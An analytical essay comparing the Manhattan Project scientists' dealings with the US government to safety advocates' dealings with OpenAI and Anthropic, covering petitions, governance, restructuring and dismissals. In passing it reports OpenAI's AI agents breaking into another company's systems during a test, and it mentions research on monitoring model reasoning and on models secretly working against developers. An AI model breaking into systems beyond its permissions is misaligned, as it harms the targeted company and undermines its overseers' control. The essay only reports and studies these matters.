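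On 16 June, the four members of the Scientific Panel reported in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that their fellow scientists disagreed with one another (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But it recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and asking them how to cooperate. The Interim Committee accepted only part of this recommendation, advising President Harry Truman to mention to the Soviet leaders that a new weapon was coming.

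Four eminent physicists had considered a demonstration and turned it down, so its rejection is poor evidence of exclusion. The aide's lie is better evidence because it kept Franck from arguing his case to the man who would advise the president.

### The Szilard petition

Szilard had already tried to reach Truman in the spring through James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to pass on his memorandum. In July Szilard drafted a petition asking Truman not to use atomic bombs in the war at all. This first version gained 59 signatures in Chicago, but *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* reports that Szilard never submitted it and instead softened the text to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published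 detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities himself.

Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed that version, by the usual count. Gest, a microbiologist who had signed as a young chemist at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, searched the archives decades later and made the best attempt at a total. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he reports 67 signatures on the Chicago text, at least 67 on an Oak Ridge text that called for a demonstration, and 18 on a petition of 13 July, or about 152 in all. More people at Oak Ridge might have signed if the military had not stopped the petition there as a security risk. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating Szilard's petition. Teller later recalled being told that scientists had no business meddling in that kind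 of political pressure.

Szilard wanted to send the petition directly to the White House, but his colleagues pressed him to use official channels. He gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves, and Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Truman was still in Germany for the Potsdam conference, and Stimson's assistant put the petition in a secret file.

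Nichols told Groves that the collected petitions generally supported the existing plans, and cited a poll of the Chicago scientists. Fifteen per cent chose whatever use was militarily most effective, and 46 per cent wanted "a military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender before full use. Nichols later added these figures together and wrote that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. But one can equally add the 46 per cent to those who wanted a demonstration in the United States, which gives 72 per cent in favour of a demonstration first.

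In May 1946 Captain R. Gordon Arneson, a War Department officer, wrote that nobody had forwarded the petition because the proper authorities had already settled the question, the president was out of the country, and the scientists had had an adequate chance to express their views through the Scientific Panel. The panel had mentioned the scientists' disagreements, but it reported a month before Szilard finished his petition, and its members disagreed with Szilard.

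Delivering the petition would probably not have changed the outcome. Szilard did not expect it to, and Gest thinks the project had too much momentum. Truman later told an aide that he had considered a demonstration and decided against it. But officials who opposed the petition controlled the only channel they allowed it to take, and the scientists had no way to find out that it had not been delivered.

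After the war Groves looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard but found none. He even asked Winston Churchill's scientific adviser whether Szilard had revealed secrets to the British, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Few of the signers of Szilard's petition went on working on weapons, some because they could not get a security clearance and others because they no longer wanted to. Two official lists sort the Chicago signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and often give the dates they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. The labels are suspicious, but the dates alone are weak evidence of this because the whole project was losing staff.

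### What the scientists won in 1946

In October 1945 the government backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts, with up to ten years in prison for anyone who broke its secrecy rules. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed it. They sent representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week and campaigned publicly for civilian control, freer research and international control of atomic weapons.

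This time the scientists had leverage. They could speak openly about the bomb, and the public wanted to hear from the people who had made it. The League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a trade union federation, joined them (National WWII Museum, *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). The government also needed researchers, who no longer felt obliged to work for it now that the war was over. Fermi had been willing to accept the bill, but he warned that its controls would make scientists unable, rather than unwilling, to work for the government.

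Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Groves objected to its weak security rules and to civilian custody of the weapons, but Congress transferred the project from the army to a new Atomic Energy Commission, a full-time board of five civilians.

The scientists won less on secrecy. A spy scandal in February 1946 hardened opinion in Congress, and late amendments added severe punishments. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the new legal category of "restricted data", which covered all data on making atomic weapons that the government had not explicitly declassified, perhaps including what people worked out for themselves. The penalties for mishandling it included death.

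Nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, wrote a book from published sources to show that secrecy was futile. The book described implosion, the compression method used in the Nagasaki bomb, which they did not know was still secret. Groves insisted that they remove the passage, and they agreed. When the new commission inherited the dispute, it had to consider recovering the copies the scientists had already sent out.

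Civilian control was also less secure than it looked. The Act the scientists had secured created a military liaison committee and left the final decision with the president, who could order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. Under Truman the commission kept nearly all the weapons, but from Dwight Eisenhower's presidency onward the military held almost the entire stockpile, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

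### The hydrogen bomb

The Act also gave scientists a formal advisory role. Oppenheimer chaired the new commission's General Advisory Committee, whose members included Fermi and James Conant, a chemist who had sat on the Interim Committee. Another member, Glenn Seaborg, had signed the Franck Report, so dissent in 1945 did not bar everyone from office.

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The commission asked its advisers whether the United States should respond with an all-out effort to build the "super", or hydrogen bomb. This weapon would use an atomic bomb to ignite a far larger reaction in heavy hydrogen. Adding more of this cheap fuel would make the explosion bigger, with no clear limit.

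The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October, with Seaborg away in Europe. None of the eight members present supported an all-out programme to develop the super, or hydrogen bomb, although they gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. They did recommend more work on tactical atomic bombs and steps towards producing more nuclear material.

Oppenheimer, Conant and four others thought the country should promise unconditionally not to build the hydrogen bomb. They argued that it could be used only to slaughter civilians, that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that the United States could answer any Soviet hydrogen bomb with a large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to make the American promise depend on the Soviet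 response. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. All eight wanted the government to declassify enough information for a public statement.

Other scientists disagreed. Lawrence and Teller lobbied for the weapon, and Seaborg had written before the meeting that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back. The commissioners were split too. They told Truman in a report, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that the question could not "be finally resolved within the Commission". Truman asked the secretaries of state and defense and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, to advise him.

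On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950)). In a letter catalogued as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he also told Lilienthal to release no further official information on the subject without his approval. Both decisions went against the advisers, who had asked for restraint and a better-informed public.

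The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb lost the argument, but the officials responsible heard their full case before deciding. In that respect they did much better than Szilard. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, by York, a physicist who had run a weapons laboratory, concludes that their advice was basically correct. Others argue that the speed of the Soviet programme was a reason not to wait. Oppenheimer dropped his opposition after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, and the United States tested its first hydrogen device the next year.

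### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer left the General Advisory Committee in 1952 but remained a consultant with access to secret information. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional official, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered an end to Oppenheimer's access. In December Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition and was now the commission's general manager, sent Oppenheimer the formal charges.

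Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's friendships with Communists, his prewar donations to their causes, and his changing accounts of them. In 1943, for example, he had given security officers a false story about a friend who had approached him about passing information to the Soviet Union. But Nichols also charged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, had continued to oppose it after Truman decided to pursue it, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

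A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. An extract in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* shows the board's counsel, Roger Robb, questioning Oppenheimer closely about the 1949 report. Oppenheimer said the committee had told the commission that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. Robb read back the majority's statement that a super bomb should "never be produced", and Oppenheimer conceded that the committee opposed the programme itself and not only a crash effort.

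The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. One of the majority's reasons was that he had not supported the hydrogen bomb programme enthusiastically enough after Truman approved it. On 29 June the commissioners upheld the result by four to one. Their majority relied on his "character" and associations, and said that his opinions on the hydrogen bomb had not affected their decision. Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, dissented.

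The commission's disclaimer is hard to accept as a full explanation. The government had known about most of Oppenheimer's Communist associations when it cleared him in 1947, and the main change since then was his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, which the commission's new chairman, Lewis Strauss, had fought for. But opposing the bomb was evidently not enough to ruin a scientist, since Rabi had condemned it in stronger language than Oppenheimer and was chairman of the General Advisory Committee in 1954. Oppenheimer's old associations and his lie made him vulnerable, and his influence on policy gave his opponents a motive to use them.

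In December 2022, 55 years after J. Robert Oppenheimer died, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision against him because she found that the commission had broken its own rules. For example, its hearing board had relied on files that his lawyers could not see. She did not decide whether, on the evidence, he should have kept his clearance.

### Were the scientists partners at all?

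Arguably, the government did not betray the scientists, because they were advisers and an elected government was entitled to overrule them. The Scientific Panel took this view of its own role in 1945, when its members wrote that as scientists they had "no proprietary rights" in atomic energy and no special competence in the political and military problems it created. Many scientists believed that building the bomb gave them a right to help decide its use, but no president had promised them that right. Today's disputes between AI companies and the US government also raise the question of whether the builders of a technology have a right to help decide its use.

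The objection is a good defence of Truman's decisions in 1945 and 1950. A small group of physicists had no better claim than the president to decide how to end a war, and it would be alarming if experts could veto a government's decisions because they had built its weapons.

The appeal to democracy does not excuse the treatment of the petition. Szilard had asked the president to decide, and unelected officials kept the request from him. Secrecy also weakens the appeal, since voters and most of Congress could not judge a weapon they had never heard of. At Oppenheimer's hearing, Rabi told the board that a government that did not want a consultant's advice need only stop consulting him. Oppenheimer's clearance was due to expire the day after the commissioners voted. They could have let it lapse, but chose to rule publicly against him, which warned other advisers that they could be punished for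 unwelcome advice.

The scientists never acted as a single bargaining party. Oppenheimer discouraged the petition at Los Alamos and accepted the May-Johnson bill, which put him at odds with the Chicago scientists but served him well in 1945. He, Fermi and Conant had endorsed military use, and they went on to advise the new commission, while Szilard went almost unpunished but had little influence on nuclear policy. In 1954 Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better than Oppenheimer's. Teller kept his access to the government, though many colleagues stopped speaking to him.

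Oppenheimer's past cooperation protected him no better than the Tudeh party's had in Iran. The government could, however, forgive past dissent in someone who had become useful. Eugene Wigner had signed Szilard's petition and carried it to Oak Ridge, where a colonel reportedly shouted at him for it. He was a firm supporter of American military strength when he joined the General Advisory Committee in 1952.

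## OpenAI and its safety-minded backers, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's safety-minded backers obtained several promises, some of them in writing, whereas the atomic scientists helped the American government without obtaining any promise about how it would use the bomb. The lead actor in the OpenAI case is the company's management under its chief executive, Sam Altman.

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI company, had already tried a similar bargain. They sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition that Google set up a board to oversee the ethics of their work. Google never disclosed the board's members. The founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would have given DeepMind more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021, as Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that year. Because the founders had already sold the company, they had little left to withhold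 except their own work.

### Contributions and promises

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Elon Musk, a co-founder, gave it $38 million in its first years, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million and received a board seat, which Holden Karnofsky held until 2021. Researchers who worried about the dangers of AI also worked there, and their presence suggested to outsiders that the company took those dangers seriously.

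In return, the backers got a non-profit board whose duty was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. When OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital, the board kept control of the subsidiary and OpenAI capped investors' returns.

The safety-minded backers also got the OpenAI Charter of 2018, in which OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. In the Charter's example, this might apply if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

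The clause was meant for the race that safety advocates feared. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and the rival has no right to demand help. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics, found the Charter still on OpenAI's website in September 2026 but little public evidence of how the company regards the clause. Altman had recently said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

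In late 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues, and together they went on to found Anthropic. OpenAI's safety-minded staff thus lost some of their most senior members. In the coalition model, such departures can give a lead actor decisive control even if it grows no stronger.

### The board dismisses Altman

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo did not. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, published in May 2024, summarises later reports that Altman had allegedly misled one director into believing that McCauley wanted Toner removed. An investigation concluded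 in March 2024 that his conduct did not require his removal.

Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal authority to dismiss Altman as chief executive. But Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computers, offered him a job and said it would hire staff who followed him. About 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of the company but lost almost all its employees, and they gave way within five days.

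The staff had reasons besides loyalty to side with Altman. Many expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the directors had told them almost nothing that would help them judge the dismissal. Myerson's model of a leader whom his captains can depose depends on the captains turning against him if he breaks his word. At OpenAI, the board had the power to depose the leader, but the employees whose work the company needed sided with him.

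The safety-minded employees did not act together either. Transformer reports that four of them, including the researchers Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed the letter, though Leike called on the board to resign. Sutskever changed sides and supported Altman's return.

Toner and McCauley lost their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

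### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Sutskever and Leike to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power over four years, according to a CNBC report that appears in Romanian in Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, so the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more chips. The four-year period also let OpenAI put off providing most of the promised computing power.

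The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI closed the team, saying it was integrating the group across its research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling for computing power. He had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities. By his account, he resigned because he had lost influence, which makes his resignation a result of exclusion.

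That August Altman reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 per cent, but for safety measures in general, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. A company can meet such a pledge partly by counting work it would have done anyway. Outsiders cannot check either man's statement without OpenAI's records. The success of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, also offers an ordinary explanation for the shortage, since every research team then had to compete with paying customers for chips.

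Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI, not all of them by choice. In April the company dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner disputed this, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Kokotajlo resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and gave up his equity so he could criticise it. Until that May, OpenAI had clauses requiring employees to stay silent and allowing the company to revoke stock options it had already granted. Altman said the company had removed the clauses.

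*OpenAI Report Card (2026)*, an advocacy page, lists three more safety-focused teams that OpenAI has since dissolved: AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. This is weaker evidence than Leike's complaint about resources, because a company can close a team and continue the team's work elsewhere.

### The restructuring

OpenAI next proposed a restructuring, and its first plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed the company to change the plan. In 2025 it agreed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation under the non-profit's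 control.

The two attorneys general let the revised plan go ahead that October. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The limits on investors' returns disappeared. The main conditions were these:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
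- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' returns.
- The safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings.
- The company must publish the Charter and report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission.
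- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a new mission for the company.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sends disputes to a San Francisco court and prevents either side from ending the agreement alone. This gave OpenAI's promises a clearer outside enforcer than before. But the agreement binds OpenAI only to the attorney general and gives donors and researchers no rights. In South Africa, by contrast, officials and provinces could go to court over their own guarantees.

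The foundation's independence is also doubtful. Its control depends on a special class of shares that its own board may choose to give up, and nine of its eleven directors sit on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of the non-profit ever imposing its values on the business. He overlooked the non-profit directors' failed attempt to do so in November 2023.

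Later evidence partly answers him. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a model delay, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, acknowledges that it is encouraging but adds that the committee consists of part-time directors and has no publicly known dedicated staff. It is also unclear whether the committee knew of the security failures before July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

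In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, to its board and safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. OpenAI Report Card argues that the company timed the appointment for publicity. The restructuring agreement required a second director who sat only on the foundation's board, but the company could have met that requirement with someone less worried about losing control of AI.

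### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued to enforce the original bargain. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly by turning OpenAI towards profit. He sought Altman's removal from the board and damages for OpenAI's charitable arm. Altman and OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a non-profit forever, that Musk had known this, and that he sued because he could not control the company. By then Musk also owned a competitor, xAI.

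After a three-week trial in California, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed Musk's claims. The court therefore did not decide whether the founders had made a legally enforceable promise, or whether the restructuring broke it. The time limit is a problem for any ally who relies on a court, because an ally who still hopes to influence a lead actor has good reason not to sue it and may miss the deadline while waiting.

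### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on the written reasoning that many AI models produce before they answer. People can read this reasoning to check what a model is planning. Korbak and Balesni wanted companies to avoid designs that would hide it. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had investigated the July break-in. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up.

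The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes what led to the dismissals. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published a story claiming that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages to write to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on METR's investigation. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information.

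The three researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety and working with outsiders. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and each gives a different account of what OpenAI told them:

- Korbak says that the company blamed the way he communicated with METR but never specified what he had done wrong and put nothing in writing. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believes that the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI.
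- Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for preserving readable reasoning, but says that he had permission to discuss it with him and had removed company secrets.
- Wang says that the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She says that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

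OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in an open letter. In its full statement, reprinted by Financial Express, the company denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. It did not object to Wang's email access in itself. OpenAI has not published the details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

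The public evidence does not settle which account is right. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and disappearing messages make it harder for anyone to prove what they did or did not send. It had also tolerated open criticism. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and happy that he was allowed to say so, as the blogger thezvi records. But OpenAI's remark about the email access does not make clear what Wang did wrong. The dismissals also removed three of the staff most involved in opening the company to outside scrutiny, without the written charges and hearing that Oppenheimer received.

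The two accounts may also describe the same conduct. An investigator who suspects a leak and a researcher trying to win an evaluator's trust can interpret the same messages differently, especially when the rules are unclear. The three asked OpenAI to state how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. Whatever the motive for the dismissals, Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders.

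### Outside assessors

On 12 September, before the dismissals, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, as Anthropic had done. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to withdraw the promise, but on 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations. The terms below come mostly from announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

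| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months. OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
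| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

These arrangements fall well short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information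 or Apollo establishes it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company with this much say over an investigation is not under independent investigation. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its assessors can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, much more than most outsiders could see before. Thezvi welcomed the four assessments but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Employees' testimony would matter most for checking that, and Wang worries that they will be too afraid to give it.

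### Money and a stock listing

OpenAI defends its changes first on financial grounds. Training frontier models costs far more than donors gave it. Musk's contribution and the Open Philanthropy grant totalled $68 million, while by late 2026 the company had annualised revenue of about $50 billion and still needed more capital. In June of that year it filed confidentially for a stock market listing. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reports that Altman had called a listing the most likely path, given the company's size and need for capital.

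By December 2026, the OpenAI Foundation was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, credits the restructuring with giving the foundation access to significant resources. In March, the foundation had announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year.

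OpenAI also says that in September it paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. In an essay summarised by The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), Altman and Brockman call for shared limits on how capable AI may become, so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

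OpenAI's need for capital was a good reason not to remain a pure non-profit, but it does not explain why the first restructuring plan would have removed the non-profit's oversight. Investors were evidently willing to accept that oversight, since OpenAI reached a valuation of $852 billion with it in place.

OpenAI expects to list its shares in 2027. A listing will give it a source of money that does not depend on safety-minded backers. In a December memo, Brockman told staff that revenue would be their most important business metric, though he also told them to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission" (Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*). The restructuring agreement has no exception for a listing, but Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm publicly that the foundation's powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will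 survive one.

### The five questions

1. **What did the allies contribute?** They gave money, endorsement and research. OpenAI had used up the first two by the early 2020s. It still needed researchers, but in November 2023 the staff as a whole and Microsoft had far more leverage than the safety specialists did.

2. **What did the lead actor promise?** OpenAI promised control by a non-profit, help for a careful rival, computing power and, later, access for evaluators. It has kept the first in a weaker form and has not had to act on the second. It has fallen short on evaluators' access and, by Leike's account, on computing power, both of which require the company to keep giving something up after the announcement.

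3. **Who could enforce the promises?** Until 2025 this was mainly the board's job, and the staff overruled it in practice. The attorneys general now have a stronger position, and Bonta has shown that he will go to court. In November 2026 he sued the company and the foundation over the July break-in under state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiries. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it will keep working with his office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

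4. **What changed when control became decisive?** Altman's management gained decisive control of the company, though not of AI, in November 2023. Toner and McCauley lost their seats as a direct result. The departures of 2024 are harder to attribute to it, because the success of ChatGPT was changing the company at the same time, and Amodei's group had left three years earlier. The restructuring agreement has since put some legal limits on that control.

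5. **What did the allies keep?** They kept a safety committee that can stop a release and has delayed some, a seat on it for Christiano, and a limited role for evaluators. Former employees can criticise the company in public, and many do.

The evidence supports different degrees of exclusion for different people. Leike's complaint, if accurate, describes the first degree, being ignored on policy. The limits on evaluators are not clearly the second degree, loss of access, because OpenAI never gave them the access that Altman promised. Toner and McCauley lost their posts, which is the third degree. Korbak, Balesni and Wang also lost their posts, but whether that was exclusion or ordinary discipline depends on facts that OpenAI has not released. The old clauses on stock options threatened people who spoke out after leaving with punishment, the fourth degree, though Altman said in 2024 that OpenAI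 had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

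## Anthropic and the safety community, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI's safety-minded staff. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that they said they started the company in 2021 to build one around safety from the beginning. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had written most of OpenAI's Charter. The lead actor in this case is the group of seven founders who run Anthropic. Its safety coalition consists of the investors, employees and commentators who expected the founders to be more careful than their rivals.

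The case is unfinished. Anthropic's models lead some rankings, but no company controls the technology, because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. It is less clear whether Anthropic's founders control their own company. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, under rules that divide power between the founders, a trust and, on some matters, the employees.

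### What supporters gave and what they expected

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and longtime donor to AI safety work, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021. That money mattered because the company had no product yet. By the middle of 2024, Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google, according to TIME. Its stock market listing and a private sale of shares to technology companies brought in another $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Safety-minded investors could no longer influence Anthropic by threatening to withhold money.

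Employees are in a stronger position, because the company needs their work every week. Jan Leike joined Anthropic after resigning from OpenAI in 2024, and one insider estimates that Anthropic has most of the field's talent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose the company because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and says that those companies then become much more interested in it. Amodei has an incentive to tell this story, but if it is even partly true, Anthropic would lose recruits by dropping the practices that attracted them.

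Other supporters let the company benefit from their reputations. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in 2026, was an early member of the trust that helps govern Anthropic.

Like Karnofsky, Amodei expects rivals to copy a careful company that succeeds commercially, and he calls this a "race to the top". Because this is a prediction about rivals, supporters cannot hold Anthropic to it. Those who wanted something firmer could point to two written arrangements: a policy on when the company would hold a model back, and the trust, which would eventually choose most of the board.

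### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered the next level of risk. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a model's release if the safeguards were not ready, even though it had strong commercial reasons to continue.

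In the first version of the policy, Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without fully doing so. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was nearing a threshold, and that these were still missing. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page did.

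This was a small breach, if it was one at all. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards and said it had ruled out the need for stronger ones. But a supporter who relied on the 2023 text would have had to compare two long documents to learn that it had changed.

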